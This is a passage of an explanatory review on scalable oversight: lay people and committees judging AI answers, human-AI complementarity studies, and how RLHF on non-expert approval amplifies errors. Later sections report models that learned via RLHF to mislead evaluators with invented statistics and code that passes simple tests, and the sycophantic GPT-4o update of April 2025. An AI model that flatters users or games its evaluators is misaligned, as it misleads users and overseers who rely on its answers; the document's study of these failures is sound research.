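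A person's override record may also reflect what they risk by disagreeing with the algorithm. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because they changed what judges risked by being lenient. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in defendant misconduct. A judge's override rate can therefore change as an election approaches even if their skill stays the same.

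## Lay people judging a language model's answers, alone and with AI help

A lay person who checks a chatbot's answer about contract law usually has less legal knowledge than the chatbot. AI developers increasingly face this problem with their own models. Research on how to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

Researchers test a method of oversight on questions whose answers they know. They choose questions that lay people can't answer but a model often can, let the lay people question the model or get some other help, and count how often the lay people end up right. A good method would make the lay people more accurate than the model without teaching them the subject.

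How good a method looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. In a common design called consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always accepts that answer scores 50%, so consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, has beaten it in several experiments. But a chatbot normally gives the answer it would choose, and someone who always accepts that answer is as accurate as the chatbot. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) knew of no published test in which such a method helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's own answer.

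### Questions about law, medicine and an invented language

In their first study, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific to answer four questions each, with two options per question. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question, and then revised their probabilities. When the researchers asked the model directly, it got exactly three of each person's four questions right.

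Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that participants would do better than the model, which was right 75% of the time, but they did significantly worse.

Participants had instructions to ask the chatbot about specific facts, to put each option to it as a true-or-false question, and to reset the chat and ask again to expose contradictions. Half of them also knew they could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning became much more accurate, but the offer made no significant difference. Nobody earned the bonus, though one person's long conversations came close, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think those conversations mostly gave the model more chances to revise its answers.

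Each participant saw one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in total, and participants ended up right on 72 of them, a correction rate of about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have got wrong about 18% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. When a model is right three times out of four, reviewers with a correction rate of 38% lower accuracy if they get wrong more than 12.5% of the questions that it answered correctly.

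Only 40 of the 72 corrections came from careful questioning, in which the participant noticed a contradiction in GPT-3.5's answers or pieced together the right answer from them. Those 40 amount to about 21% of the model's errors. Another four participants seem to have clicked the opposite of what they meant, and six learned nothing useful and were apparently lucky. In 20 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. It may also have switched from a right answer to a wrong one in other chats, which would account for some of the damage.

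Lay reviewers can find errors without knowing the subject by catching contradictions. This works only if the model contradicts itself, and a model whose errors are consistent with each other, or one that is deliberately deceptive, might not.

Recchia and colleagues had planned to exclude people with professional experience in law or medicine, but dropped this rule when too few people took part. Participants' initial accuracy of 55% suggests that few of them were experts. The paper's main text attributes the 75% baseline to GPT-4, while its appendix attributes it to GPT-3.5. If the main text is right, participants were compared with a stronger model than the one they talked to.

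### Reading arguments for both answers

Before the chat, half of the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, which was not significantly below the model's 75%. The other half scored 69%, which was significantly below the model's accuracy. The four-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of about six points, so the arguments may have had no overall effect.

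On questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. This is probably because they moved less towards the model's answer. Overall, though, the probabilities they gave were less accurate, since the model was usually right and they trusted it less. If the model were right 95% of the time, the benefit on its errors would also count for only a fifth as much.

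### Twenty minutes of web research

A lay reviewer at work can usually look things up. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks and paid them $17.50 per question. For each question, the freelancers saw a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without other AI tools. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, but the freelancers knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

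The participants ended up right 74% of the time. Half of them had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and that half scored 73%. The lists may have been poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, people with a list did significantly worse than people without one. In the second wave, when participants were offered $15 for each correct answer, there was no difference.

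After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. An AI answer about surgery might contain nine true statements and a false conclusion. Someone who confirms the nine statements may trust the conclusion more, though they have learned nothing about it. The research still had some value, since participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

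Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. This group is too small to compare averages, but its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against four for people who saw the answers and had no research list. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This spread would be expected if most people who saw an AI answer kept it, because that would raise the weakest researchers' scores and lower the strongest researchers' scores.

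### A more hopeful experiment from 2022

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), lay people who chatted with a model about difficult questions did better than the model alone and better than people without it. This was true on both MMLU, a set of exam-style factual questions, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts.

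Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the chat records and found that people did worse on the factual questions when they talked to the model for longer. Right answers followed an average of 4.5 messages and wrong ones 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Such people can answer more questions correctly than the model without being able to judge its reasoning, because they already know some answers that it gets wrong. If so, their advantage will disappear as models get those answers right.

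The reanalysis doesn't establish this, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong whatever their strategy. It also doesn't explain the result on reading comprehension, where the length of the chat made no difference. The 2022 result is still evidence that lay people can improve on a model, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so on subjects they know nothing about, which is why Recchia and colleagues chose law, surgery and Lojban.

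### Where people were right and the model was wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test on tasks that resemble the supervision of AI systems. Its 416 raters, also from Prolific, judged 3,957 items. In some tasks they decided whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In others they answered factual questions, solved puzzles or guessed which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer was taken as the committee's answer.

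Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. These percentages are (1 − a)c and a·d, the two sides of the break-even condition, so replacing Sonnet's answers with the committees' would lower accuracy by 2.8 points. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78.0% of items.

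People also added more than a second AI would have. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash than with the committees'. Always choosing the correct answer when either model had it would have given 74.9% accuracy on the test items. Doing the same with one model and the committees would have given 78% to 79%, depending on the model.

These raters needed no special training to recognize what Sonnet had missed. They refused 48 dangerous household tasks that Sonnet would have let the robot carry out, while Sonnet caught only two that they missed. But they also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet allowed, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that they allowed. In reports from an AI stock trader that had received an insider tip, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive when the raters did not, and the raters made the opposite mistake twice. Almost anyone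 knows something about kitchens and lies, so people with no legal training can still be fairly expert at these tasks.

The 12.7% probably overstates how much people could add to AI in general. Shi and colleagues picked tasks on which a model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model leaves little to correct. They rejected one test of spotting hidden flaws in code because a model already scored 95.8%.

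### Help that made people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without indicating which it rated most likely. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Committees that saw the candidate answers were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided committees. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they also agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 653 right and 347 wrong. With the candidate answers, committees would go from about 498 to 546 correct on the items Sonnet got right, and from about 127 to 71 on the items it got wrong, so their total would fall from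 625 to 617.

The table gives the correction and damage rates that would result if the committee's answer replaced the model's.

| | AI alone | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers lost (d) | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 65.3% | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 65.3% | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, no help | 63.4% | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 63.4% | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% |

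With candidate answers, the committee caught 44% fewer errors, and catching errors is the main reason to use a committee. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this, because the difference there is small. Both kinds of help also made raters worse at spotting danger. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

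The bottom row of the table shows that, with the smaller questions, committees of three lost so few of Gemini's right answers that they finished about a point ahead of it. On the items set aside for testing, they scored 66.5% against Gemini's 64.9%, a statistically significant difference. The improvement required all three people, since a single rater with the same help was right about 64% of the time on those items. Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on them, so switching models would have worked at least as well as adding people.

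Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study instead of randomly assigning people to conditions, so different people may have signed up for each. In one task, only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings. Still, copying the model explains why raters with AI help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. A difference in ability wouldn't easily explain both changes, because weaker raters should do worse on all items.

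The overall averages are more easily distorted. On one large set of questions, the software at first couldn't read the format of a quarter of the unaided answers, and these missing answers produced most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions. Shi and colleagues found and fixed the fault.

One task also skews the average for the candidate answers. On 300 factual questions written to require web searches, committees did 26.3 points worse with the candidates than without. That is a loss of about 79 questions, compared with about 32 overall, so committees did slightly better with the candidates on everything else. Sonnet had no web search when it wrote the candidates. Some unaided raters may have searched the web themselves, and seeing the candidates may have led others not to search, but there is no record of who did. These questions account for only about 30 of the roughly 220 corrections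 that disappeared, so searching alone does not explain the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%.

Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's suggestions. In the main deception task, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the raters who chose a suggestion picked the right one. In one example, a chatbot told a user that people of "my demographic" were statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked what it knew about their gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct reading, but two of the three raters who saw them chose the other one.

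This seems to conflict with the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where seeing both sides helped people when the model was wrong. The results may differ because of how well the AI argued for the answer it didn't favor. GPT-3.5 was told to argue for each answer in turn, whereas Sonnet gave brief reasons for several possibilities and sometimes made the right one sound far-fetched. In the deception example, it introduced the correct reading with "one could argue", and hiding the model's ranking does little if people can infer it from such wording.

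The smaller questions could mislead raters in a similar way. For questions about different cultures, Gemini had prefilled answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own. In another task, raters chose between two replies to a user who was worried about the art of television writing. One of Gemini's questions was which reply offered the more empathetic and detailed validation, and its prefilled answer was the reply that the user had liked less. All three raters who had Gemini's help chose that reply, while all three unaided raters chose the other one.

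### Rules for choosing between the two answers

Another approach is to collect the human and AI answers separately and have software choose between them. This avoids the copying, and with unaided committees and Sonnet it could in principle raise accuracy to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several rules for each. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test data, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

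Some rules helped a little. Choosing whichever source gave more consistent answers raised accuracy across all test items from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%, a significant gain but less than a tenth of the 12 points possible. Having a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it did no better than using either source alone.

The main difficulty is that a model is often consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the committee got right, so a rule based on consistency kept the wrong answer. Rules that accepted more of the human corrections also accepted more human errors. One rule for Gemini avoided these errors only by never choosing the committee's answer.

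*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the earlier study that Shi and colleagues extend, had a similar result with a larger gap between people and AI. Lay raters were right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 68.9%. The best rule for combining the two scored 69.3%, which is about four extra right answers out of 952, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of that size. The raters were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. By these figures, replacing the AI's answers with the raters' would have corrected roughly 29% of its errors and lost roughly 40% of its right answers.

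Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two likeliest answers on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had got right, where raters gained 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Unlike raters in the later study, they didn't get worse on the AI's errors, but their accuracy may have had little room to fall, since they seldom knew the answers to these questions.

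Splitting tasks into smaller questions helped with reading comprehension but not with detecting deception. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. The raters couldn't make up for this by answering the questions well.

### Accusations that people wouldn't accept

Most of these raters trusted the AI too much when it was wrong, but people may also trust an AI too little when it accuses someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 members of the public rated the truthfulness of short personal stories, such as accounts of a car accident. The participants saw ratings from a supposed lie-detecting AI, which the researchers had invented to control how often it was right.

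When the AI was right 89% of the time, its ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the participants' ratings. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true story gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Participants therefore failed to use much of the information the AI gave them. When the AI was right only 54% of the time, the participants' AUC was 0.57 and the AI's was 0.54, which was not a significant difference.

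The loss came mainly from stories that the more accurate AI rated as lies. Participants moved those ratings an average of 17 points towards truth on a 100-point scale, but when the AI rated a story as true, they moved the rating only three points towards a lie. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume honesty and that calling someone a liar has a social cost.

Participants also moved further from the AI's ratings when its accusations were more confident, which gives the paper its title. This may be weak evidence of how they reacted to confidence, because someone who ignored the AI and rated every story as probably true would also end up further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one. Either way, participants made the AI's ratings less accurate.

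An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), which Loconte and colleagues describe, used a real algorithm that detected lies with 69% accuracy. When people could adjust or overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance. The random-override formula predicts this result if people ignored the algorithm completely and could only guess.

Lack of professional expertise can't explain much of this. People whose jobs involve detecting lies are not significantly better at it than anyone else, according to research that Loconte and colleagues cite. In one comparison, untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4% and algorithms between 69% and 77%. Better methods help more than job experience does, since people can reach about 70% with structured techniques or simple cues, such as how detailed a story is. A company that replaced lay reviewers with former detectives would probably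 still get worse results than from a good algorithm alone.

### Quiz players who improved on their AI teammates

The clearest recent success involves people who were good at the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team had up to three people and two AIs. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Gor and colleagues report that people and AIs did better together than either alone.

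The players rarely replaced their own right answer with an AI's wrong one, doing so in 1.7% of cases. They passed up a right AI answer in 3.9%. In another 5.5%, discussing the suggestions led them to a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had at first.

The questions favored teamwork because their writers mixed precise facts, which people forget, with wordplay and indirect cultural references, which the AIs often misunderstood. One question began by describing a man with a large head and a colorful top hat in a work of art. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. Someone who knows the artwork can recognize that mistake at once, while a lay rater would have only the AI's confidence to go on. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance.

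The players could also learn which AIs to trust, because they saw how often each one was right and chose their AI teammates again before each game. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Raters in most of the other experiments got no such feedback.

On other questions, an AI could answer without the team's approval, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Players couldn't check these answers, but they could turn an AI off for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by doing this than they would have by leaving their AIs on. They gained 79% of what they could have with perfect foresight, though they usually acted later than they should have. The exception was a strong team that turned its AIs off too readily.

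When skilled players' first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, they failed to switch to the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time, a weakness that resembles one seen in doctors. Strong teams were especially prone to it. Gor and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence, but the mistake is also reasonable, because two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one that disagrees. It becomes a serious problem when people and AIs tend to make the same errors.

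Lay people may also contribute more if the AI helps them without giving them an answer. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Xu and colleagues describe the same study as one in which people and AI together did better than either alone. The raters needed no background in the subject because they could check the evidence themselves.

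## Training a model on the approval of people who cannot check it

When a developer trains a model on people's approvals, endorsement errors cause damage. How much depends on how the training turns those people's judgments into the model's behavior.

The best-known way to train a model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect annotators' judgments of which answers are better, called preference data, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

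Ordinary people are good judges of much that RLHF teaches, because much of it is style, such as a warm tone or a clear layout. For mathematics and code, developers have added training on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check rather than someone's opinion. The problem is answers that neither a program nor the annotator can check, such as advice about a lease or a rash.

### From a 60% preference to an 86% error rate

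A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 0% or 100%. Training finds the scores that best match the annotators' choices. Suppose A is a fluent wrong answer, B is a plainer right one, and annotators prefer A 60% of the time. The fitted gap is then

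r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model has done its job perfectly, since it predicts exactly what annotators choose. But it now scores the wrong answer higher.

The developer then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, so a small β allows a lot of drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the formula for the optimum, though their β is the inverse of the one used here. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For a model choosing between two answers, this means

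odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the model gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies those odds by about 58, so the model gives the wrong answer about 86% of the time, even though four in ten annotators preferred the right one.

The table shows the result for other levels of preference, always starting from a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

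| Share of annotators' choices favoring the wrong answer | Wrong after training, β = 0.5 | Wrong after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% |

Training amplifies the majority preference among annotators. Even mediocre annotators can therefore remove an error almost completely if most of them judge it correctly, but if most of them prefer the error, it becomes the model's usual answer.

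A 60% preference for the wrong answer is plausible. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, lay people favored the wrong answer on 62.5% of the questions the chatbot got wrong. They had talked to the chatbot first, so annotators who see two answers side by side might do better.

In practice, training usually stops short of this optimum, and the size of the effect depends on the developer's choice of β and on how the model answered before training. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is small when the model almost never gives one of the two kinds of answer. In the example, if the model had given the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, training would raise that to about 5%. Training therefore does less harm to a model that already knows the subject well.

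### Random mistakes and shared bias

Annotators make some mistakes because they misread a sentence or click the wrong button. Collecting more labels averages these out. If each label on a question has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five labels is wrong 32% of the time, but the majority of 101 is wrong 2% of the time.

Annotators may also make the same mistake because the wrong answer looks better to anyone who doesn't know the subject. If each label is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong 68% of the time and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time, so buying more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

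Although developers often collect only one label per pair of answers, the reward model learns from thousands of pairs. Misclicks form no pattern for it to learn, but annotators' preference for confident answers runs through the whole dataset, and the reward model can apply that preference to subjects no annotator saw.

Annotators' average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every question, and a developer trains it to the optimum with β = 0.1. One team of annotators picks the right answer 56% of the time on every question, and training on its labels raises the model's accuracy to 99%. Another team picks the right answer 60% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the right answer looks odd to a non-expert. This team is also right 56% of the time overall, but training on its labels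 lowers the model's accuracy to about 83%. Training on this team's labels would lower the model's accuracy whenever the misleading questions made up more than about 11% of the total.

Measuring how often annotators agree wouldn't help much either. Low agreement would reveal careless annotators, but people who share a misconception also agree very often. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers don't report agreement at all.

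In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in a public preference dataset to test how much damage wrong labels do. Randomly flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores a small reward model gave to preferred and rejected answers. A larger model took about 33%. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact.

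This is a bad sign for non-expert annotation if lay people's mistakes cluster on close calls, which seems likely. But the test was harsh, because Wu flipped every label in the hard group, whereas annotators who guessed would get half of them right. A small score gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a pair needs specialist knowledge, since two equally good recipes would also score about the same.

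Random errors also do some harm. As Wu flipped more labels, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the length of the answer rose from 0.16 to 0.39, the latter when half of the labels were wrong. Developers could easily miss this problem at low error rates, because flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

A reward model's own scores don't show whether it was trained on bad labels. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained with half of its labels flipped did no better than choosing at random, yet the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

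Wu also tested 50 participants on Prolific, who compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. This is weaker evidence of poor labeling than it seems, because they had made their choices before the swap and no longer had both answers in front of them. It is more worrying that their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when random choices would match 50%.

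Careless annotators may also err in a consistent direction, in which case their errors do not average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found this pattern among inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm have no answer key, so the remaining annotators were not necessarily closer to the truth.

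### Rewarding agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

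The reward favored the correction for most prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement rarer on those prompts and more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement, which fits the arithmetic above.

Annotators may favor agreement because they think it is kinder to the user, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's misconception, in which case more knowledgeable annotators should help. Part of the bias toward agreement might also come from the reward models, which have to identify a right answer before they can reward it.

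Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Someone who believes a myth about vaccines is more likely to ask a question that assumes it, and more likely to reward an answer that confirms it. A separate annotator might not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this conjecture, but it matters for any developer who trains on users' ratings.

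Another proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In theory, the right penalty stops training from increasing such agreement while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. But someone or something has to identify the false beliefs, and annotators who share those beliefs can't do this.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF

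*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. People judged whether each output was correct without being told which version had produced it.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases.

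Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Students in a pilot study had mostly used two or three simple tests, so the reward was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available.

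| | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The arrows show the change from before RLHF to after it. The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three cases, although the models had barely become more accurate. The right-hand column shows the rate of endorsement errors on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the change in that rate isn't due to a change in which questions the model failed.

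Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other in the same argument, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because the model had supported it with invented statistics.

After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its errors were easier to catch. Students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard.

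Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators were short of time and information, which is different from lacking expertise. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. The students knew Python well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare evaluators of different ability. A non-expert with unlimited time might be just as easy to mislead, because they couldn't check the claim either, but the experiment doesn't test that.

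### The objection to the reading results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report that they tried to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that this was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage.

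The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so the model could only improve how convincing it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

A later run of the Chatbot Arena version gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model that could handle the length, and added instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and instructions but the shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from letting both models see the full passage.

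Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. This is a reasonable defense of using a reward model that can't see the passage, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, since a chatbot answering questions about a document can normally read it.

The objection greatly weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. Chandna and colleagues looked for cases where the reward went up while accuracy went down. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Their repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how often people would approve those answers.

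Their repair also let the reward model see the passage and compare an argument with the text, so a right answer had a better chance of scoring higher than a persuasive wrong one. That result is encouraging for training on the approval of judges who can check the work, but it is little evidence about training on the approval of judges who can't.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues think this could have contributed to the effect, but they didn't rerun the training. The result also rests on ten students, with a p-value of 0.049, and on a reward that imitated human approval. It is moderate evidence that if training rewards passing a superficial check, people who use the same check will approve more bad work.

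Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They note that training on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, has already caused this kind of problem in a real product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release it.

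OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

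It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the model again without them and compare the two versions. It reports no such comparison in its account.

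Users are in some ways worse placed than paid annotators to judge these replies. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may not know enough to recognize bad advice, and may badly want a particular answer. They also rate the reply moments after reading it, long before they find out how the advice turned out. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in this situation, because the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply.

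OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, though none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. But these tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on them. The programming students had a similar problem when they checked programs with the kind of simple tests that the training had rewarded.

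Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI weighed their vague doubts against the favorable data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is some evidence that a few people with relevant expertise can notice a problem that doesn't show up in thousands of ratings. But the testers didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and their doubts about this one would be weak evidence if they had doubts about every release.

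After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgments even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes should make it easier to catch a sycophantic model before release, but none of them removes users' ratings from training.

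## Choosing and testing annotators for preference data

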